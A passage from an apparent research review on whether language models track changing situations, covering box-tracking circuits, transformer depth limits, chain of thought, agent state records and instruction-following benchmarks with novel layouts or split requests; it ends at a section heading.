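The model handles objects that someone puts into a box much as the retrieval circuit handles objects that were there from the start. Four groups of attention heads again pass on a position. The heads that collect information from the statement are mostly different, but they do the same job, and the position is represented along nearly the same directions in the activations.

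### A tag that removes an object everywhere

Removal is harder to trace because the model succeeds by leaving a word out. Tang and colleagues trained probes to classify each pair of object and box as never together, together now, or separated by a removal. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", they could read the removal at both "jar" and "2". When they erased that information at "jar", the model listed the jar again, but erasing it at "2" had no effect. The model therefore relies on a tag that marks the jar as removed, regardless of the box.

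Consider a text in which Box 0 holds a pill and Box 3 holds a jar and a pill. It continues "Remove the pill from Box 0" and ends with "Box 3 contains the". On Tang and colleagues' account, this is what happens:

1. The word "pill" in the instruction gets a removal tag.
2. At the end of the text, the heads retrieve the two objects that belong with Box 3, the jar and the pill.
3. The tag lowers the score of "pill", although it came from an instruction about Box 0.
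4. The model lists the jar and leaves out the pill.

Because of this shortcut, Tang and colleagues predicted failures on three kinds of harder items, and they wrote 300 items of each kind. They then erased the tag in the items where the model had failed.

| Situation | Object wrongly left out: 13 billion / 70 billion | Failures repaired: 13 billion / 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% / 49% | 66% / 59% |
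| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and one loses it | 56% / 27% | 73% / 74% |
| Someone removes an object and then puts it into another box | 62% / 1% | 24% / 50% |

Predicting new failures from a mechanism and then finding them is much better evidence for the mechanism than explaining known failures. The repairs support the explanation for the first two situations, although the percentages are for whichever layer worked best. In the third, the model also has to get the order of events right, and erasing a tag can't correct that. The 70-billion-parameter model failed so rarely in the third situation that its 50% figure is based on about three items.

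The repair identifies the cause of the error but does not fix it. When the pill's tag is removed, the model puts the pill back in Box 3, but the earlier experiment suggests that it would also put the pill back in Box 0 if asked about that box.

The larger model's 1% is hard to explain if the tag permanently suppresses an object. In that model, the later "Put the peach in Box 0" evidently outweighs the earlier removal. Tang and colleagues also found that removing an object from the queried box suppresses it more than removing it from another box, which suggests a weaker mechanism that takes the box into account. They could not trace the whole path from the tag to the answer.

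### Whether the finding holds for models that do the task well

Most of the detailed results come from Code Llama, which is bad at this task. The experiments used plain sentence completion, with which it named the exact contents of only 5.1% of boxes after one operation, or 12.6% excluding empty boxes. It usually got the first object right, and several of the analyses include only those cases. Still, a model that can't do the task may lack a record that a better one would have. The 70-billion-parameter model did much better with solved examples in its prompt, but it was also probed with the plain completion. In Code Llama, adding two examples changed some of the side effects of removal, so the prompt may affect how the model does the task as well as how well it scores.

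Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The models read texts in which Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S then change places, and the models have to say what R contains. The study is a useful check because the model it reports on most fully had perfect accuracy.

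Patching showed that information about the sock came directly from the original mention of the sock. If the model had rewritten its record at the swap, that information should have passed through the updated box. Information about which boxes had been swapped travelled separately, and patching it had a stronger effect at the end of the question than at the end of the swap sentence. Oh and Demberg conclude that the model leaves the original pairs of boxes and objects unchanged. When asked about box R after it has been swapped with box S, the model replaces R's label with S's and retrieves the object with that label. In a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for 38 randomly chosen heads. The result held with more boxes and an additional, irrelevant swap.

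So models that succeed can also compute the answer at the end. But some of the work happens earlier, because the model stores compact information from the swap sentence and applies it later.

The evidence has other gaps. Tang and colleagues used linear probes, which can miss a state that is present in a different form, as happened with the Othello network. Their three models date from 2024 or earlier and answered without writing out any reasoning. The texts are lists of commands about numbered boxes, such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and a model may handle a story about a scarf in a drawer differently. Drożdż and Heilbron used stories, and models of about 70 billion parameters are nearly perfect on them.

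### Whether a situation computed on demand counts

If a language model works out what is in Box 3 only when someone asks, one can argue that it has no situation model, just a good way of searching the text. It fails the criterion of incremental updating, because readers in the event-indexing model compare each event with the situation so far, and a language model without a current record has nothing to compare the event with. Someone who had kept track of the boxes would notice that "Remove the hat from Box 0" makes no sense when the hat is in Box 3. The 70-billion-parameter Llama omitted the hat from Box 3's contents in about half of such items. The removal tag also misrepresents the situation, since it effectively marks the hat as gone when it is still in Box 3.

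One reply is that, on the memory-based view of reading, people also recover earlier information when a later word calls for it. Much of the evidence from ordinary reading fits that view. Yamakoshi and colleagues add that nobody can list everything that remains true and everything that changes after each event, so any interpreter has to be "lazy" and work out only what the task requires. The computation should then be judged by its results. A shopkeeper who adds up the receipts whenever a customer asks about an item knows the stock as well as one who updates a ledger after every sale, provided the receipts are complete and the sums are right.

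That condition separates the two complaints. Lateness alone is a weak objection, because in the swap experiments a model gets the new situation right without having rewritten the old one. The removal tag is a real fault, but the fault isn't timing, since a ledger that struck out every pill in the shop whenever one was sold would be just as wrong. A model that answers correctly on demand about any object, after any sequence of changes, has something that functions as a situation model. The models that Tang and colleagues studied have it only in part.

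The comparison with people is limited, though, because people update at least some facts as they go. In Altmann and Kamide's experiment, listeners looked towards the table where the glass would be before any question about it. Updating in this way lets people notice a problem without being asked about it.

The box experiments all ended by naming the box whose contents the model had to report. An instruction like "Throw away the tin" names the tin but doesn't ask what is in it. The experiments don't show whether such an instruction triggers the same computation as "The tin contains the". If it doesn't, the model could throw away the biscuits inside the tin. For following instructions, this could matter more than whether the model's record counts as a situation model.

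## When the model writes the situation down

The models in the box experiments had to answer immediately, so they had a single pass through their layers to work out what was where. A model that writes out its reasoning first gets a new pass for every token and can record the situation in those tokens as it goes. This helps most when the effect of each change in a text depends on earlier changes.

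### Why one pass can run out

Five cups stand in a row, with a coin under the cup at position 1. Someone swaps the cups at positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 5. The coin moves from position 1 to 3, then to 5, stays there during the third swap and ends at 2. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends at 3. The description of the swaps doesn't include the coin's final position, and a reader has to know where the coin was before each swap to tell whether that swap moves it.

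The obvious method is to compute each state s from the previous one and the new event x:

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t)

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains why tracking the coin through the swaps is awkward for a transformer. Within a forward pass, activations influence only higher layers, at the same token or at later ones. If the model works out the coin's position after the first swap in layer 10, it can apply the second swap in layer 11 at the earliest and the third in layer 12, so a long enough series of swaps needs more layers than the model has.

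Merrill and Sabharwal proved a more general limit in 2023. As *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains, a transformer's depth stays the same however long the text is, so a fixed-depth circuit can reproduce whatever it computes in one pass. The circuit may grow wider for longer texts, within limits, and its gates perform simple operations such as AND, OR and majority vote. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve.

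*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) applied this result to tracking a situation. Following arbitrary swaps of five cups is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. If the two classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow the five cups through swap sequences of every length. A light switch is much easier, because the model only has to know whether the number of flips is odd or even, and it can count them in any order. This limit doesn't apply to three or four cups either, because a fixed number of counting steps is enough to track them.

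Most theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026, Anthropic published a proof that two other classes, VP and VNP, differ. These classes concern circuits that add and multiply. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional classes.

Merrill and colleagues also trained small networks on rearrangements of five objects. A simple recurrent network, which revises one running state at every step, learned the task with a single layer. Transformers with a fixed number of layers did not, and neither did state-space models, a newer kind of network that also carries a running state from token to token. The update in a state-space model is so simple that a computer can work out all the steps in parallel, which makes training fast but confines these models to TC⁰. When the researchers modified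 a state-space model so that each token could change the update, it learned the task with one layer.

The theorem concerns texts of unlimited length, so it explains less about actual failures than one might expect. In theory, a network that combines swaps in pairs, the method Li and colleagues found evidence for, needs only about seven layers to track 100 swaps. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 layers, yet without written reasoning its accuracy was close to chance after two swaps among three people. Both the number of people and the number of swaps are far below the theoretical limit. Mozer and colleagues note that even when enough layers can solve a problem, training won't necessarily find the solution, and this seems to be what happened with Llama.

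### Which texts need a chain

A reader can follow most everyday descriptions of change without working through every step. Ai2's *StateBench* (2026), a test of state tracking in long documents, separates problems that require only the latest update from harder ones.

| Text | How to find the current state | Does it need a chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Omar puts the key in the drawer, then in his coat | Find the latest move | No |
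| Someone flips a light switch several times | Count the flips | No |
| Ana walks five steps right, three right and two left | Add up the steps | No |
| Five people repeatedly trade coins in pairs | Follow the trades in order | Yes |
| A program repeatedly swaps the values of five variables | Follow the swaps in order | Yes |
| A chess record gives only the squares each piece leaves and enters | Follow the moves in order | Yes |

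The wording of a chess move affects how much the reader has to keep track of. "Knight to f3" names the piece, but a reader of "g1 to f3" has to know already what is on g1. Merrill and colleagues prove that tracking a chess game in the second notation is as hard as tracking the five cups, and add that standard notation may make it easier.

Mozer and colleagues attribute much of the transformer's success to such shortcuts. A transformer can look back at the whole text, so it can often retrieve a fact instead of keeping track of it. It can also track people or objects independently when they don't affect each other. If Omar and Nadia both move about the house, each person's location depends only on that person's moves.

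### When a conclusion comes too late

Depth can cause problems long before a model runs out of layers. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, Fred takes the day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, gave advice on footwear for a river bank, but when asked whether Fred would find a cash machine there, it said this was highly likely.

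Research by Lepori and colleagues on a smaller model, Gemma 2, suggests a cause. The activations at "bank" mixed the two meanings in the lower layers and represented only the river meaning in higher layers. Lower layers at later tokens can't use the higher layers' result, so they may already have linked "bank" with cash machines before that result is available. Mozer and colleagues say newer models make this mistake much less often, so better training can evidently reduce the problem even though the restriction on information flow remains.

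The main proposal is recurrence, which means feeding the results of one step back into the network at the next. Sending activations from a high layer back to a low one would let the network carry a state forward indefinitely. Repeating the same layers several times isn't enough, because the state still moves upward with every event. But with this feedback, the network would have to process its training texts one step at a time, losing the parallel processing that makes transformers quick to train.

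Mozer and colleagues therefore suggest several compromises. A network could feed its state back once per sentence instead of once per token, or developers could add recurrence only after ordinary pretraining. Some modified state-space models, such as DeltaNet, still train in parallel but can track more than an ordinary transformer can. The paper doesn't test these suggestions against one another.

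### Using the text as memory

Chain of thought solves the problem without changing the network. Once a model has written "the coin is now at position 3", it processes those words from the lowest layer upward, like any other text, and only has to apply one more swap to write the next state. The chain can therefore grow with the number of swaps while the network's depth stays the same.

The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes proofs that use the same idea. They show how a transformer can imitate a general-purpose computer by recording the computer's state and memory contents in the tokens it writes. With no limit on the length of its reasoning, a transformer could in principle carry out any computation.

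*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026), however, cites a proof by Kraus and colleagues that, under certain assumptions about vocabulary and the encoding of word order, transformers with chain of thought still can't learn from short examples to solve all longer cases of problems beyond TC⁰. So a model that follows ten swaps perfectly in writing may still fail on a thousand.

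A model that writes down the state after every event keeps part of its situation model in the text. It meets the criterion of incremental updating even if its activations contain no running record of the state.

### How much writing helps

Rezaee and colleagues tested models with and without an instruction to write out their reasoning. Besides the scenario with three people changing places in a line, they used one with three people exchanging what they held and one with three rooms whose lights depended on five switches. The table gives the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, first without written reasoning and then with it.

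| Number of changes | Places in a line | Objects in hands | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 96% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 2 | 54% / 88% | 58% / 72% | 90% / 98% |
| 4 | 56% / 78% | 38% / 90% | 86% / 100% |
| 6 | 52% / 82% | 34% / 84% | 88% / 96% |
| 8 | 62% / 76% | 24% / 82% | 82% / 98% |
| Guessing | About 50% | About 33% | About 50% |

Each figure comes from only 50 texts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the improvement on both kinds of swap is large. Llama did far better on the lights without writing anything, probably because that task needs no chain. In the printed prompts, a switch always turns a light on or always turns it off, whatever the light's previous state, so the last switch that affects a room determines the answer.

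Writing helped weaker models much less. When the task was to track places in a line, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54% to 85% after one swap, but only from 48% to 56% after two. The smallest Llama gained almost nothing. Rezaee and colleagues found that the struggling models failed to update the state coherently in their own reasoning. These models did better when people moved a given number of steps instead of swapping places because, as their written answers show, they added up each person's moves separately instead of following the chain of moves.

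GPT-4o was nearly perfect on swaps in a line whether or not the prompt asked for reasoning, but it was probably writing out the steps in both cases. Its answers grew longer as the number of changes increased, with a correlation of 0.91 when the prompt asked for reasoning and 0.85 when it didn't. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that it could follow the swaps without writing them out.

Each step in a written chain can also introduce an error. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects itself, it has an 82% chance of completing ten steps without an error, but a 36% chance of completing fifty. Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models and found that their accuracy without tools fell below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 steps. On a test of rearrangements, models that could use tools scored 76–94%, while those that relied on written reasoning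 alone scored 17–42%.

Yiu attributes the decline to a limit in the architecture, partly because further training on reasoning of ideal length improved accuracy by less than three percentage points. That result is weak evidence, because another training method might have worked better. The finding that tools help is more useful in practice, since a program can keep an exact record of the state while the model selects actions based on it.

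### Training a model to keep a record

In chain of thought, the model determines what gets written down. Li, Nye and Andreas (2022), in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, instead supplied the states during training or in the prompt, to keep models from contradicting what the text had already established.

They did this in two ways. In one, they trained the model to encode the states of entities in its activations. In the other, they prompted the model to write descriptions of the situation between the sentences of its text. In the story of the cellar key, the model might add "The key is in the drawer. The tin contains biscuits" after Omar's two actions, then continue with Nadia's message. People had to annotate only a small number of texts, because another procedure inferred the missing states in the rest. Coherence improved by 4% to 11%. The gain shows that supplying the situation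 helps, though the models of 2022 had far more room for improvement than current ones.

More recent work tries to do without both annotations and words. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained networks to produce intermediate states as lists of numbers, which the networks then used as further input. They checked only the final answers during training, but started with easy problems and gradually moved to harder ones. On three tasks, the method matched or beat others that needed correct intermediate steps. The tasks were working out whether a count is odd or even, finding out whether a path connects two points, and adding long numbers.

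These tasks are much simpler than a story, so the result doesn't show that a network could learn to record a described situation this way. If it could, the record would take less computation than written reasoning, but a person would again need a probe to read it.

### Planning from a record that has gone wrong

An agent, a model that acts in several steps, can fail because its record of the situation is wrong or because it chooses a bad action despite a correct record. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tried to find out which happens first. They used three simulated tasks: moving through rooms with locked doors, calling programs that depend on one another's results, and moving objects between rooms and containers.

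At each step, the model read a written record of the situation and chose an action. A second call to the model then updated the record based on what had happened. A third call checked the action for errors but couldn't change anything. The simulator kept the true state, so Song and Cai could compare it with the record after every step.

In the task with rooms and containers, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with five things to track and always failed with 20 or more. Song and Cai then examined failed runs near the point where success dropped. They counted a record as failed when its average agreement with the truth over the most recent steps fell below 50%. Across the three tasks and two models, the record failed before the first invalid action in 71–78% of these runs, at the same step in 22–26%, and after it in at most 3%. The record typically failed two steps before the invalid action.

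This is good evidence that a bad record usually precedes a bad action. It fits the agent's design, since the agent chose its actions by reading the record. But Song and Cai didn't replace a failed record with the true state to see whether the agent recovered, so they haven't shown how many invalid actions the bad records caused. Some other difficulty might have disrupted both the record updates and the planning.

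Two of the reported results are also hard to reconcile. For GPT-4o mini in the task with rooms and containers, average agreement was still 73% two steps before the first invalid action. But according to the other result, agreement should already have fallen below 50% in at least half of the records by then. Both can be right only if the other records were nearly perfect or if agreement had partly recovered in some of the failed ones.

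The claim of a sudden collapse is weaker. Song and Cai argue that ordinary errors should accumulate gradually, whereas a limit on how much an agent can track should produce a sharp drop. But small errors can also produce a sharp drop when a task has many steps. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 40 steps without an error 67% of the time, compared with 13% for an agent that gets 95% right. Song and Cai also chose their main task partly because success had dropped sharply in a pilot study, which makes a similar drop in the main experiment less surprising.

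The results also don't support the paper's claim that stronger models can track more things before they collapse. GPT-4o mini reached its limit at about 19 things, compared with about 16 for the larger GPT-4o and about 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### What a written record is worth

Mozer and colleagues call chain of thought a "cop out" for inferences that people make without effort. Someone reading a novel doesn't have to keep repeating how two characters are related. This is a fair point about efficiency, but when a model writes the state down, anyone can read "The key is in the blue tin" in its notes and correct it before the model acts, without training a probe. Moving the state back into the activations would remove that advantage.

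A written record can still leave out the fact that matters. Notes that place the key in the drawer and the biscuits in the tin are accurate, but they leave out that Nadia hasn't heard about the move. A false note can do more harm than a missing one, because the model may base every later step on it. The model can look up a missing fact if it still has the original text.

The record may also have no effect on the answer. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to think of a number from 1 to 100 and respond to guesses. In thinking mode, the model wrote that it had chosen 42. It correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60, but answered "lower" again to a guess of 42, although its choice of 42 was still in its input. This single conversation shows that a model can fail to use its own record, but not how often this happens.

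Comparing answers with and without writing gives some indication of whether the model uses what it writes. Llama could hardly follow two swaps without writing and usually succeeded with it, so the written steps probably contributed to its answers. With the lights, it was usually right either way, so it may have written a correct record without using it to answer. A direct test is to change the record, for example by moving the coin from position 3 to position 4 in the model's notes, and check whether the rest of the reasoning uses the new position.

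## Measuring instruction following when the situation is new

A model can follow many instructions without representing a situation, so a high score on an instruction-following test may not be evidence of a situation model. Whether it is depends on what the instructions require and what is new about them.

### Three kinds of instruction

"Write under 100 words" constrains the output's length, so a model can obey it whatever the text is about, and a short program can check the result by counting. To obey it, the model has to track how much it has written, but not the situation the text describes.

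The instruction "Stop when the last box is empty" depends on a state that changes. If the text includes a sentence stating that the last box is now empty, the model only has to detect that sentence. If the text only describes objects going in and out, the model has to work out the contents from the moves. Following the instruction then requires a situation model, or at least the part of one that concerns the boxes.

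"Put it back where it was" has no definite meaning outside a situation. If Omar moves the cellar key out of the blue tin, someone who arrives later can't learn where it was by searching the room. Instructions like this are the strongest candidates for needing a situation model. But a model could get the simplest stories right by naming the first place mentioned, so a good test needs objects that move more than once.

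Instructions with many nested conditions add a separate difficulty, because a model can have all the facts right and still combine them wrongly.

A test of instruction following can be new to a model in several ways. The wording may be unfamiliar, the constraint may not have appeared in training, or the instruction may reverse a convention, for example by using "true" to mean "false". A familiar request may also be spread over several messages, or apply to a room where the objects have changed places. A model that handles one of these changes may fail on another.

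### Unseen constraints

IFEval, the usual test of whether models follow output constraints, uses only 25 types of constraint, and even some models with two billion parameters score above 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned those 25 types rather than the general skill of following constraints. They wrote 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and combined them with real users' requests in a 300-prompt test called IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models, scored below 50%.

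Training helped, but some of what the models learned was specific to the constraints they had practised. Tülu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model, improved from 82.4% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 28.9% to 45.9% on IFBench when a program checked each reply and rewarded the model for meeting the constraints. Models did worse when the numbers in the test constraints fell outside the range used in training, for example if they had practised limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then had to keep to fewer than 20. Training also made models more likely to put a constraint ahead of the task when the two conflicted, as in a request for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word.

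Scores have since risen a lot. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Some of the rise may come from training on similar constraints, since the 58 types have been public since July 2025. But even a perfect score would not be evidence of a situation model, because a program can check every constraint using only the prompt and the reply. *LIFT* (2026) adds constraints that apply to only part of the output, and the same is true of these. They require the model to find the right part of its own text, but not to know what is true in the situation the text describes.

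### A request that arrives in pieces

Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take before he has 60? *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits problems like this one into pieces, and a simulated user reveals at most one piece per turn. In the paper's example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives his rate and target, and mentions the melting last. An answer given before the last piece would be three hours. But eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A listener who represents Jay's growing pile of snowballs only has to lower its growth rate after hearing about the melting.

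Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming and summarising, splitting the request over several messages reduced scores by an average of 39%. When all the pieces came as a list in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original score. This comparison also tests how models handle new wording, because the list rephrases the original request. Most models handled the rephrasing well, but three of the weaker ones, including Claude 3 Haiku, kept only 86–92% of their score.

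The models could often combine the parts of a split request, but not reliably. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and compared the 90th percentile of the scores with the 10th. In the 2026 version of the study, splitting the request lowered the 90th percentile by only 16% on average, but more than doubled the gap between the two percentiles, to about 50 points. The two models that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

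Laban and colleagues also tried restating the request, using four of the tasks.

| How the request arrives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in the original words | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece per turn | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| One piece per turn, then a message restating everything | 76.6% | 66.5% |

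In the last row, the final message contains everything that the single message contained, and the model has already had several chances to answer. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than with the single message. Forgetting earlier messages can't explain the drop, so the likely cause is the presence of the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested that explanation on five models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Splitting the request still made results worse, by an amount that varied with the task and the model. In 977 of 2,989 cases, the result was clearly worse than with the complete request. The researchers then replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the last reply again. This raised scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale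 from 0 to 1.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. But each conversation had about six replies to try, and results vary a lot from run to run, so some of the improvements were probably luck. Earlier replies seem to cause part of the problem, but their average effect is small.

Multiple turns alone don't cause the drop. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o a document to translate two sentences at a time, its score didn't fall, because the earlier translations stayed correct as new sentences arrived. In the snowball problem, by contrast, one new fact changes the whole answer. Such changes also make a situation model hard to update, so the language models might be failing to keep their representation of the problem up to date.

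*Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this idea some support. Accuracy dropped by up to 65% when information came in pieces, and training a model to maintain a short running memory substantially reduced the drop. Even when given the full conversation, that model beat models trained on full conversations. However, in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li et al., 2026), training models to hold back when they couldn't yet answer raised the multi-turn result from 62.6% to 75.1%. A model that waits for the last piece can solve the whole problem at once and has nothing to update. Since both remedies help, we can't tell from them how much of the drop comes from poor updating and how much from answering too early.

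*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects to this finding, claiming that Laban and colleagues revealed the pieces in random order, which could make a problem incoherent. This seems to misread the study, both versions of which describe a simulated user that chooses whichever piece fits the conversation. A more serious limitation, which Laban and colleagues acknowledge, is that no real person took part. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds a similar gap beyond their tasks, when models answer from documents that they retrieve.

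### The same instruction in a new layout

Controlling a robot is a more direct test of whether a model connects an instruction with the current situation. In *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026), nine models were given camera images and an instruction to carry out with a simulated two-armed robot.

Many robot tests show a scene in which only one task makes sense, so a model can succeed without using the instruction. Guo and colleagues measured how much a scene leaves for the instruction to determine. If K_s is the number of tasks that the model practises in scene s, K is the total number of tasks, and every task has equally many demonstrations, the average is

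H = Σ_s (K_s / K) · log₂ K_s

An instruction supplies zero bits of information about which task to do when the scene has only one task, and four bits when it has 16. RoboFollow averages 3.78 bits, compared with 0.88 for LIBERO, an older set of robot tests.

In one scene, similar-looking blocks lie near a red ball, a green ball and a red cylinder. The models practised instructions such as "pick up the block to the right of the red ball". For the test, Guo and colleagues swapped objects, such as the two balls, but left the instruction unchanged. The correct movement was always one the models had practised, though for a different instruction. The intent score measures whether the robot reaches for the right object, even if it then fails to grasp it. The table gives the scores of two models, π0 and its successor π0.5, before and after the change.

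| What the instruction specifies | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A block, by its position relative to another object | 98.2% → 0.0% | 99.1% → 45.5% |
| An object, by its colour, size or shape | 95.6% → 77.5% | 100.0% → 77.5% |
| A route and a final orientation | 96.3% → 69.8% | 85.0% → 66.9% |
| An order of actions, an exclusion or a condition | 84.1% → 26.5% | 84.1% → 34.0% |

π0 would sometimes have been right if it had picked blocks at random, so its score of 0.0% suggests that it kept reaching for the place where the correct block used to be, as though "to the right of the red ball" named a fixed spot on the table. The instructions did affect performance, since π0.5 scored only 16.0% on the original layout without any. But a model can use an instruction to select a practised movement without working out what the instruction refers to in the current scene.

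The last row includes instructions that depend on the state. In one, the robot must do one thing if a bowl has something in it and another if the bowl is empty. When the bowl was empty, the models often did the wrong thing.

New wording could be just as damaging. In the route task, Guo and colleagues replaced "avoid passing over the red slab" with "pass over the green slab" and described the final orientation differently, without changing the required behaviour. The share of these tasks that π0.5 completed fell from 81.3% to 0.0%. However, the two route phrases mean the same thing only because the task offers two routes, so a model has to know the layout to recognise this.

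A model with better knowledge of the scene didn't solve the problem. Qwen3-VL, which processes images and text, answered 19 of 20 questions about one scene correctly. The researchers then added a component that produces movements and trained the two together. In that scene, the combined model's intent score was at most 6.3% after objects had changed places, even when the training included questions about images to preserve Qwen3-VL's knowledge. So a model may describe a scene correctly and still not use that knowledge when it acts.

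These results reflect a particular kind of training. The objects in a given training layout shifted by only a centimetre or two, which put little pressure on the models to learn relations such as "to the right of". More demonstrations and more varied phrasing still left large gaps, but Guo and colleagues did not try more varied layouts. The figures also don't carry over to chat models, which differ a good deal from robot models that imitate recorded movements.

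The content of an instruction can have little effect even when the layout is not new. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 390 failed attempts by three robot models and reran each with advice on what had gone wrong. The models succeeded in 12.8% of these reruns, and in 11.8% when the advice was reversed, for example by naming the opposite direction. They succeeded in 28.2% of retries without advice, but those retries had the advantage of a new random seed, while the reruns with accurate or reversed advice kept the seed that had led to failure.

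### Ten boxes and ten keys

Yang and Ettinger (2023), in *Can You Follow Me?*, tested situation tracking and instruction following together, using the ChatGPT of the time. There are ten boxes with a key in each, and an agent opens boxes and takes keys. Each test has five parts:

1. The instructions define a notation, for example that OPENED(BOX-3)=True means box 3 is open.
2. At the start, every box is closed and the agent has no keys.
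3. Two, three or five worked examples show how to list the complete state.
4. The text reports further steps, such as opening box 4 and taking key 1, without listing the state.
5. After the last step, the model has to say for every box whether it is open and for every key whether the agent has it, 20 facts in all.

In some versions, random strings replaced the names, so NvSWxzvJb(jqC-2)=True meant that a certain box was open. A model could not have learned that notation in training, so it had to get it from the instructions. Other versions reversed the convention so that "False" meant open, either by adding "not" to the definitions or by swapping the truth values. The table shows the results with two worked examples, first for single facts, then for steps with all 20 facts right.

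| Version | Ordinary names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Usual convention | 92% / 22% | 92% / 19% |
| Usual convention, starting from a later state | 95% / 46% | 95% / 48% |
| "Not" added to the definitions | 77% / 10% | 89% / 13% |
| Truth values swapped | 72% / 6% | 85% / 19% |

ChatGPT was clearly doing some tracking. Each step changes two facts, so repeating the last worked example would have gotten little more than half of the facts right. But ChatGPT usually got at least one of the 20 facts wrong. If it gets each fact right 92% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.92 to the power 20, or about 19%, which is close to the observed 22% and 19%. Small errors in single facts are therefore enough to make most descriptions of the whole situation wrong, without any general breakdown in tracking.

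Yang and Ettinger tested whether later situations are harder simply because they are more complicated, with some boxes open and others closed. They left out the early steps and told the model the state those steps would have produced. Whole-step accuracy more than doubled, so much of the difficulty came from working through the steps. With five worked examples, the evidence was mixed. Starting later raised accuracy from 36% to 60% with ordinary names, but only from 52% to 54% with invented ones. Each figure is based on just 50 texts.

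Many of the additional errors at later steps concerned boxes and keys that the latest step hadn't affected. ChatGPT might list a key as taken after one step and as not taken after the next, although nobody had put it back. Sometimes a wrong answer also became right when nothing relevant had changed. Yang and Ettinger conclude that the model failed to keep earlier states in memory. But it may have kept no running state at all, like the models in the boxes task.

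Reversing the convention lowered accuracy more when the names were ordinary, which suggests that ChatGPT partly relied on what "OPENED" and "True" usually mean. The errors also clustered. If they had been independent, 72% accuracy on single facts would have produced a perfect list about once in 700 attempts, but 6% of the lists were perfect. Perhaps the model followed the reversed rule throughout some texts and reverted to the usual one in others, although the errors would also cluster if texts with fewer steps were easier. Even with invented names, swapping the truth values cut whole-step accuracy from 52% to 12% when the model was given five worked examples.

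The 2023 version of ChatGPT is obsolete, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on newer models. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang's doctoral dissertation (2026), includes the original study but lists no new runs. Current models would probably do far better with ten boxes, but larger situations would still reveal small errors.

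## Testing whether instruction following depends on the represented situation

High scores for tracking situations and for following instructions are not enough to show that a language model uses its represented situation to follow an instruction.

### What dependence means

Suppose the blue tin holds biscuits and Nadia writes, "If the tin is empty, throw it away; otherwise put it on the shelf." The claim that a model's response depends on whether it represents the tin as empty can mean at least three things.

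| The represented state is | Meaning | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Without it, the model can't reliably choose the right action | Remove the information about the tin and see whether the model starts to guess |
| Sufficient | A model that has understood the request and represents the tin correctly chooses the right action | Look for wrong actions despite a correct state |
| A cause on the path from instruction to action | The model uses the state to choose the action | Change the represented state, leave the text alone and see whether the action follows |

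Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A model that has learned to put most tins on shelves would handle this tin correctly even with the information about the biscuits erased. The state could therefore be a cause in other cases without being necessary here. People can also have the relevant knowledge and still not act on it, as goal neglect shows.

If instruction following depends on the represented situation, then replacing the represented state s with s′ should make the model choose f(r, s′), the action that the instruction's rule r prescribes for the new state. A change in action isn't enough to support the claim, because almost any damage to a network can cause one. This test doesn't apply to instructions that concern only the output, such as a word limit.

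### How to test each claim

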